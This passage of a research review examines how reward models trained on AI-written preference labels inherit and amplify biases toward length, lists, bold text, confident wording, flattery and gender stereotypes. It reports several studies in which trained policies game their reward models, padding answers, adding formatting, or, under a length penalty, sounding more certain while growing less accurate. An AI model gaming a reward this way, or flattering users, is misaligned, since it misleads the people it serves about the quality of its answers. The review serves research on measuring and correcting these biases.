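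Fein and colleagues used math problems, which have clear right answers. They had a model pad correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477 and checked whether five reward models still scored them above wrong ones. An older model scored the padded solutions higher than the concise ones. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove length bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also penalized hedging. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average. These tests had no human comparison either, but they didn't need one to reveal a fault, because a wrong answer shouldn't score higher for being brief or confident.

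### What edited pairs leave out

Length is the hardest feature to isolate, because adding words nearly always adds information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for concise and detailed answers and compared each with its normal answers. When GPT-4 was the judge, the win rate was 16.0% for concise answers and 65.8% for detailed ones. When people judged, it was 10.8% and 61.6%. The gap was about 50 points for both, which suggests that GPT-4 has no length bias relative to people. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, where the rewriter had to add words and change nothing else, people preferred the shorter version. People seem to like information and dislike padding, so an experiment can find a preference for longer or shorter answers depending on what the extra words contain.

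The edits can also be much cruder than anything in ordinary data. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of jargon, the claim that exercise helps blood pressure becomes the claim that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". It isn't surprising that people reject this, and we learn little from it about how they would react to one or two unnecessary technical terms.

Another problem is that a lone difference is easy to notice. Two ordinary responses differ in dozens of ways, and a reader may miss that one has more bullet points, but when everything else matches, the bullets are all there is to judge. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest this as one reason why lists correlated more strongly with human choices in the edited pairs than with the labels in the training data. This evidence is weaker than it looks because most of the training labels came from AI, so the two sets differ in their labelers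 as well as their pairs. The concern is still reasonable, and it may affect people and reward models differently, because people see the two versions side by side, while a reward model scores each response separately and can't be influenced by the contrast.

Experiments can stay closer to real data by starting from ordinary pairs. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a procedure that looks for pairs on which a reward model disagrees with a human label, proposes features that might explain the model's choice, and then edits the responses. It keeps a suspected bias only if edits in both directions confirm that the feature affects the score. This avoids testing features that never cause disagreements in practice. However, the procedure treats the human label as correct, and when labels are as noisy as those for length and flattery, some disagreements will be the annotator's mistake.

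## What reward models and policies trained on AI labels learn

Edited pairs can show what a finished reward model favors, but not whether that preference came from the labels, the response pool, the language model that the developer started from, or the training method. To isolate the effect of the labels, a researcher would train two models on the same pairs from the same starting point and change only the labeler. Few studies have done this, and they mostly measure how good the trained models are, rarely how long their answers are or how often they flatter the user.

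### Changing only the labeler

Lee and colleagues came close to this ideal when they compared human and AI labels at Google. Both of their reward models started from the same small PaLM 2 model and learned from the same pairs, so only the labels differed. The resulting policies beat the starting model about equally often. They also tied in direct comparisons, where evaluators chose the AI-trained policy 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue.

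Two policies can be equally popular even if their answers differ in style. Counting the words, lists and stock phrases in those answers would better show what each policy learned from its labels.

Two further results suggest that what a policy learns depends on more than the labeler's preferences. When the labeler was as small as the policy, the trained policy still beat the starting model 68% of the time on summaries, compared with 71% for the much larger labeler in the main experiment. When the small labeler scored responses directly during reinforcement learning, with no reward model in between, the figure rose to 74%. One likely reason is that a reward model is trained on the starting policy's responses, and as the policy changes, the reward model has to score responses unlike those it was trained on. Some of what a policy learns may therefore come from the reward model's scoring errors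 rather than the labeler's preferences.

### Labels that reward flattery or stereotypes

It is easier to see what a reward model has inherited if its scores are a sum of named parts. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built such a model from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a long document on how its models should behave. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the constitution into a rubric of 329 items, each describing one behavior, and used the 89 items most relevant to their experiments. The reward for a response is

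$$r = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_{89}\, g_{89}$$

where $g_i$ is the response's score on item $i$ and $w_i$ is the item's weight.

Three open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored a set of responses on every item and ranked them by how well they followed the full constitution. Gaebler and colleagues then fitted the weights to the rankings, using the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two responses. To score sycophancy, the grader compared a response with a new response to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, so that deserved praise didn't count as flattery.

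The constitution tells models not to be sycophantic, yet the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma's rankings. It was near zero for Qwen's and negative for GPT-OSS's. An AI judge can therefore reward flattery even with written instructions against it, and a reward model fitted to its labels will pick this up. (With 89 weights and about 800 rankings, a small positive weight could also be noise.)

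Because sycophancy had its own weight, Gaebler and colleagues could penalize it. With the penalty added, they picked the highest-scoring response to each of 1,000 prompts and fine-tuned the three models on the results. They then asked each model to rate the same piece of writing after the user claimed to like it and after the user claimed to dislike it. The penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings for all three models, even for written arguments, although the training examples were poems and math solutions.

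Their test of ordinary reward models used gender stereotypes instead of sycophancy. Each prompt described a person with a male or female name and asked which of two jobs would suit them, one in which at least 90% of workers were women and one in which at least 90% were men. The researchers started with AI preferences, 52% to 58% of which already matched the stereotype. They then flipped each preference that didn't match with probability $q$, using values of $q$ from 0 to 1. They further trained five existing reward models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 400 of these pairs and used each model to choose the responses for fine-tuning a policy.

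As $q$ rose, the policies recommended the stereotypical job substantially more often. They also began to recommend films by gender, although none of the altered labels concerned films. With the rubric-based reward, recommendations changed little at any value of $q$.

This is good evidence that reward models pass on a bias in their labels, but it doesn't show whether they also amplify it. If 55% of the original preferences match the stereotype, setting $q = 0.4$ raises the share to 73%. As with the edited pairs, a reward model that only inherited this preference could still pick the stereotypical job much more than 73% of the time.

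The rubric resisted the bias because none of its items records which gender benefits from a recommendation. Some of its stability could also come from extra clean data. Gaebler and colleagues fitted the rubric's weights to 200 hiring pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings on other subjects, while the ordinary reward models received only 400 hiring pairs. The method may work less well against length bias, since a long answer can earn credit through legitimate items such as engaging with the user's goals.

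### Favoring related models

AI judges can prefer their own writing or that of related models, a bias that human labelers can't have in the same form. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) cite earlier evidence of this bias in *From Lists to Emojis* and suspect that it affected their own reward model, which they built on Llama 3. Even after they removed most of its bias toward bold text and lists, the reward model ranked a modified 8-billion-parameter Llama model above a version of GPT-4.

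A judge's preference for responses from its own model family can enter the training data when it labels a pool that contains them. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 rated its own responses highest. The rating may have been accurate, since GPT-4 was probably the best model in that pool. Human ratings of the same responses could show how much of its lead came from self-preference.

### When the reward model cares more about style than the judge

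Bharadwaj and colleagues argued for amplification by comparing reward models with people, but it is more useful to compare them with the judge that supplied the labels. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label pairs of responses to 10,000 prompts and used the labels to train a small reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B. They then tested both the judge and the reward model on RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with one that contains an error.

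RM-Bench varies style separately from correctness. In its easy pairs, the correct answer has more detail and formatting than the wrong one. In normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the wrong answer has more detail and formatting. If style and correctness each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of choosing a response, the weight on correctness, $c$, is the log-odds of a correct choice in normal pairs. The weight on style, $s$, is half the difference in those log-odds between easy and hard pairs. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of $s/c$, calculated from the reported accuracies.

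| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style weight divided by correctness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.8% | 70.9% | 48.2% | 1.0 |
| Reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels | 91.9% | 62.3% | 13.6% | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 83.6% | 71.7% | 52.1% | 0.8 |
| Reward model trained on Qwen3-14B's labels | 89.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% | 4.1 |

The reward models weighted style relative to correctness four to five times as heavily as the judges did. When the wrong answer looked better, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels picked the right one only 13.6% of the time. This is some of the clearest evidence that a reward model can amplify its labeler's preferences.

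The theory of omitted quality predicts this result, because a model with 3 billion parameters misses many errors that GPT-4o would catch. The response pool probably strengthened the effect. It mixed responses from Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, with responses from newer models such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which tend to write better answers and format them more heavily, so formatting would have been a useful clue to quality.

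In RM-Bench one answer is definitely wrong, while many ordinary pairs contain two acceptable answers, so GPT-4o may have relied more on style when it labeled the ordinary pairs. If so, some of what looks like amplification by the reward model was already in GPT-4o's labels.

AI labels don't always lead to amplification this strong. Zhou and colleagues trained the same small model on 10,000 pairs from the Skywork collection with their original labels, most of which came from AI. Accuracy was 81.7% on easy pairs, 64.5% on normal ones and 43.2% on hard ones, which gives a ratio of about 1.5. Both the labels and the responses differed from those in the first experiment, so we can't say which mattered more. But in most of the Skywork pairs, one model wrote both responses, which gives a model trained on them less opportunity to learn formatting as a proxy for quality.

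### Larger reward models rely less on style

If poor detection of quality causes amplification, larger reward models should amplify less when trained on the same labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) allows a test of this because it reports RM-Bench accuracy for reward models of several sizes trained on the same 26 million pairs. The ratios come from the same calculation as before.

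| Underlying model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style weight divided by correctness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 91.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 91.5% | 84.1% | 67.8% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 0.3 |

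In both families, the ratio falls with every increase in size. Accuracy on the easy pairs hardly changes among the Qwen models, so most of their improvement comes from pairs where style favors the wrong response. The labels are the same throughout, so the differences in style bias must come from the models.

ArmoRM, which supplied most of the labels for the first Skywork collection, has a ratio of about 0.6 on the same benchmark. Of two reward models trained on that collection, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters has a ratio of 1.3, and a Llama model with 8 billion has a ratio of 0.4. Taken at face value, these ratios mean that the Gemma model amplified ArmoRM's style bias and the Llama model reduced it, even though both learned from the same data. The Llama figures are odd, however, because that model did worse on easy pairs than on normal ones.

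### Lists and bold text

UltraFeedback shows how models can learn formatting preferences from a judge's labels. Zhang and colleagues compared its winning and losing responses with those in two other datasets. One came from Chatbot Arena and the other from AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares models' answers with those of a reference model.

| Dataset | Labeler | Bold text, winners and losers | Lists, winners and losers |
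|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 7.6% and 4.5% | 38.8% and 31.7% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 42.8% and 16.8% | 61.7% and 50.0% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 3.2% and 2.6% | 34.5% and 27.9% |

They conclude that GPT-4 usually favors these formats more than people do. That seems right for bold text in AlpacaEval but not for lists, which appeared about 1.2 times as often in winning responses as in losing ones in all three datasets. The response pools also differ, so this comparison has the same weakness as other audits.

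Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model, starting from Llama 3 8B, on UltraFeedback pairs whose GPT-4 scores differed by more than one point. They tested it for bias toward bold text and lists, using 200 pairs for each format. The two responses in a pair were identical except that the format had been removed from one. The reward model scored the bold version higher in 89% of pairs and the list version higher in 92.5%. When they removed every training pair that contained either format, these figures fell to 49% and 52.5%, so the reward model had learned the preference from the formatted pairs rather than inheriting it from Llama.

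That doesn't prove that GPT-4 favors lists regardless of quality, since the better responses in UltraFeedback may also tend to have lists. Human labels on the same pairs would help settle the question, but none are available. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with a list in 76% of the edited pairs and the version with bold text in 90%, so the judge's bias probably explains part of the pattern.

Zephyr also learned from UltraFeedback, but the reward implied by its DPO training showed no preference for or against lists and favored the bold version only 37.5% of the time. Zephyr started from a different language model, learned from different pairs and was trained without a separate reward model, and any of these differences could explain the contrast. Knowing who labeled a dataset is therefore not enough to predict what a model will learn from it.

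A reward model can learn to prefer a format from very few labels. Zhang and colleagues started with the data without formatted pairs, then added pairs that differed only in whether the response used a list, with the list always labeled the winner. When these made up 0.14% of the data, or about 100 pairs at most, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it reached 77.5%. The same share of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

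This experiment is easy to overinterpret. The added labels favored the format 100% of the time, so even a preference of 88% is weaker than the one in those labels. Nothing else in the data contradicted them, whereas ordinary data contain many pairs in which the plainer response wins. The result mainly suggests that rare features are risky, because if only a few hundred pairs differ in, say, the use of emojis, a judge's quirk in those pairs could determine what the reward model learns about emojis.

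Zhang and colleagues then used the biased reward models to train policies. All the policies wrote more bold text and more lists than before, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither. The increase was larger when the policy kept generating new responses for the reward model to score than when it learned from one fixed batch. Generating new responses led to about as much formatting after 20,000 prompts as the fixed batch did with 60,000. A policy that keeps generating new responses can keep finding ones that the reward model overrates.

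If a policy writes more lists after training, that alone doesn't show that the labelers' preference for lists was amplified, because lists also become more frequent when the reward model has only inherited that preference.

### Longer answers, with human labels too

Length is the best-known feature that grows in training. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Tulu 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on UltraFeedback. Its average answer grew 42%, from 262 tokens to 372. A public version of the model, trained in much the same way, averaged 382 tokens.

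The preferred responses in UltraFeedback are only 13% longer on average than the rejected ones (198 words against 175, by Zhang and colleagues' count). Training on human labels also makes a policy's responses longer, so the growth in length does not show that training amplified GPT-4's preference for longer responses.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran DPO on two human-labeled datasets with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. In HH-RLHF, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of 5%. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a gap of 8%. The trained policies nevertheless wrote answers that averaged about twice the length of those in the datasets. The human-labeled datasets had smaller length gaps than UltraFeedback but led to a larger increase in answer length,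 though the two teams used different models and starting points.

An inherited length bias can by itself make answers much longer, depending on $\beta$. If 100 extra tokens add 0.1 points of reward, the best policy multiplies the relative probability of the longer response by about 2.7 when $\beta = 0.1$, but only by 1.2 when $\beta = 0.5$. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found that smaller values of $\beta$ produced longer answers.

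Lu and colleagues argue that DPO has a length bias of its own. The quantity $h(y)$ in the DPO loss is a sum over all the tokens in a response. Suppose every token in two responses has become 2% more probable since training began. A response of 300 tokens then has an $h$ of about 6, and one of 200 tokens has an $h$ of about 4. The longer response appears to have a higher reward, although the probability of each token has risen by the same percentage in both.

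SamPO, the proposed remedy, counts the same number of randomly chosen tokens from each response. With Tulu 2 and UltraFeedback, it reduced the average answer from 372 tokens to 339, removing 30% of the growth in length. It cut the average from 250 tokens to 113 on HH-RLHF but raised it from 54 to 70 on the Reddit summaries. The loss function therefore seems to be part of the problem, though how large a part varies across these experiments.

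Park and colleagues' remedy charges for length directly. They subtract $\alpha$ points of reward per token, which changes the DPO loss to

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)] + \alpha\,[\,|y_w| - |y_l|\,]\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. If the winner is longer, the second term already explains part of its win, so the policy learns less from that pair. At similar average lengths, the best policies trained this way won nearly 20% more often than ordinary DPO on HH-RLHF and nearly 15% more often on the summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Most of the extra length, then, had little to do with quality.

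The starting model also matters. When Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, its average answer went from 421 tokens to 422. Meta had already put that model through several rounds of preference training, so it may have had little left to learn about length from GPT-4's labels.

Answers still grew longer in later experiments. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Llama 3 8B policy with their reward model trained on GPT-4o labels. Across three algorithms and two sets of prompts, the policy's answers became 2.0 to 2.5 times as long. An improved reward model with about half the style bias on RM-Bench had almost the same effect, making answers 1.9 to 2.4 times as long. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since the starting model's answers were short and the length-corrected win rate also rose. The experiments included no policy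 trained on human labels, so they can't show that AI labels lengthen answers more than human labels do.

### What human labels add

If a judge's preferences carry over into training, adding human labels should dilute any that people don't share. The evidence so far is mostly about quality rather than surface features. Lee and colleagues found that combining human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone, though they think other ways of combining them might help. DDPO and DIPO use human labels more carefully, but their experiments didn't measure surface features either.

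Skywork-Reward-V2 is the largest attempt to combine human and AI labels. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million existing preference pairs and used both people and language models to check them. In the first stage, people labeled a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. For each further pair, the software found similar human-labeled examples and included them in the prompt to a group of LLM judges. It also searched for pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong and sent them for labeling. The second stage applied the same method to millions of pairs without further human work.

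To measure what each part contributed, the team ran one round of the first stage in several versions. Filtering pairs with LLM judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the LLM judges human-labeled examples raised it by 0.9 points more than LLM filtering without them.

These results look like a strong case for human judgment, but the team also compared three ways of collecting it:

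| What the annotators had | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 points |
| Also an AI-written description of the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 points |

Unaided human judgment helped only a little. Most of the gain came from better information and tools, including AI tools. So the benefit of "human" labels here seems to come more from careful checking than from people's tastes.

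None of these comparisons measured style. The finished models resist misleading style well. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version chose correctly in 86.5% of RM-Bench's hard pairs, and its style ratio was 0.3, compared with 1.0 for GPT-4o as a judge. So a reward model trained largely on AI labels can depend less on style than GPT-4o does. But the human labels, the better examples, the filtering and the amount of data could each have helped, and the published tests don't separate their effects on style.

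### Correcting one preference can strengthen another

Developers can also weaken a preference by training on data designed to oppose it, but the correction may cover only the features they thought of. The losing responses in the OffsetBias dataset, for example, are polished but wrong. After the reward model FsfairX was trained on OffsetBias, its preference for bold text in Zhang and colleagues' edited pairs fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

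Zhang and colleagues tried to correct the biases toward bold text and lists together. They trained a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks the amount of formatting and one that is pushed to be uncorrelated with it, and then kept only the second. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss in accuracy on RewardBench. Deleting all the formatted pairs reduced the bias about as much, but it removed 57% of the data and lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. The method is promising, but it works only for features that software can count.

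*Reward Bias Substitution*, published in May 2026, tests what happens to the policy when a developer corrects the reward only for length. It trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model minus a penalty for every token. It compared no penalty with two penalty strengths, with four runs of each. The table shows the averages without a penalty and with the stronger penalty.

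| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions without answer choices | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the correction a success. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

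*Reward Bias Substitution* explains this as the policy switching from one rewarded feature to another. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, as Fein and colleagues also found, so a policy that can no longer gain reward by writing more can still gain it by sounding sure. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which makes the penalty the likely cause. But shorter answers also leave less room for caveats and reasoning, so the damage may come partly from brevity itself. Prompting the starting model to write equally short answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

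A correction can also fail by reversing the bias it was meant to remove. The same paper tested a published method that estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. Across all prompts together, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. Some prompts call for longer answers, so a correlation across prompts can disappear while a bias within each prompt remains. The policy responds to the bias within prompts because it always chooses among answers to the same prompt.

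The paper also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning. None of the studies reported enough about the trained policies to rule out that the method had just replaced one bias with another.
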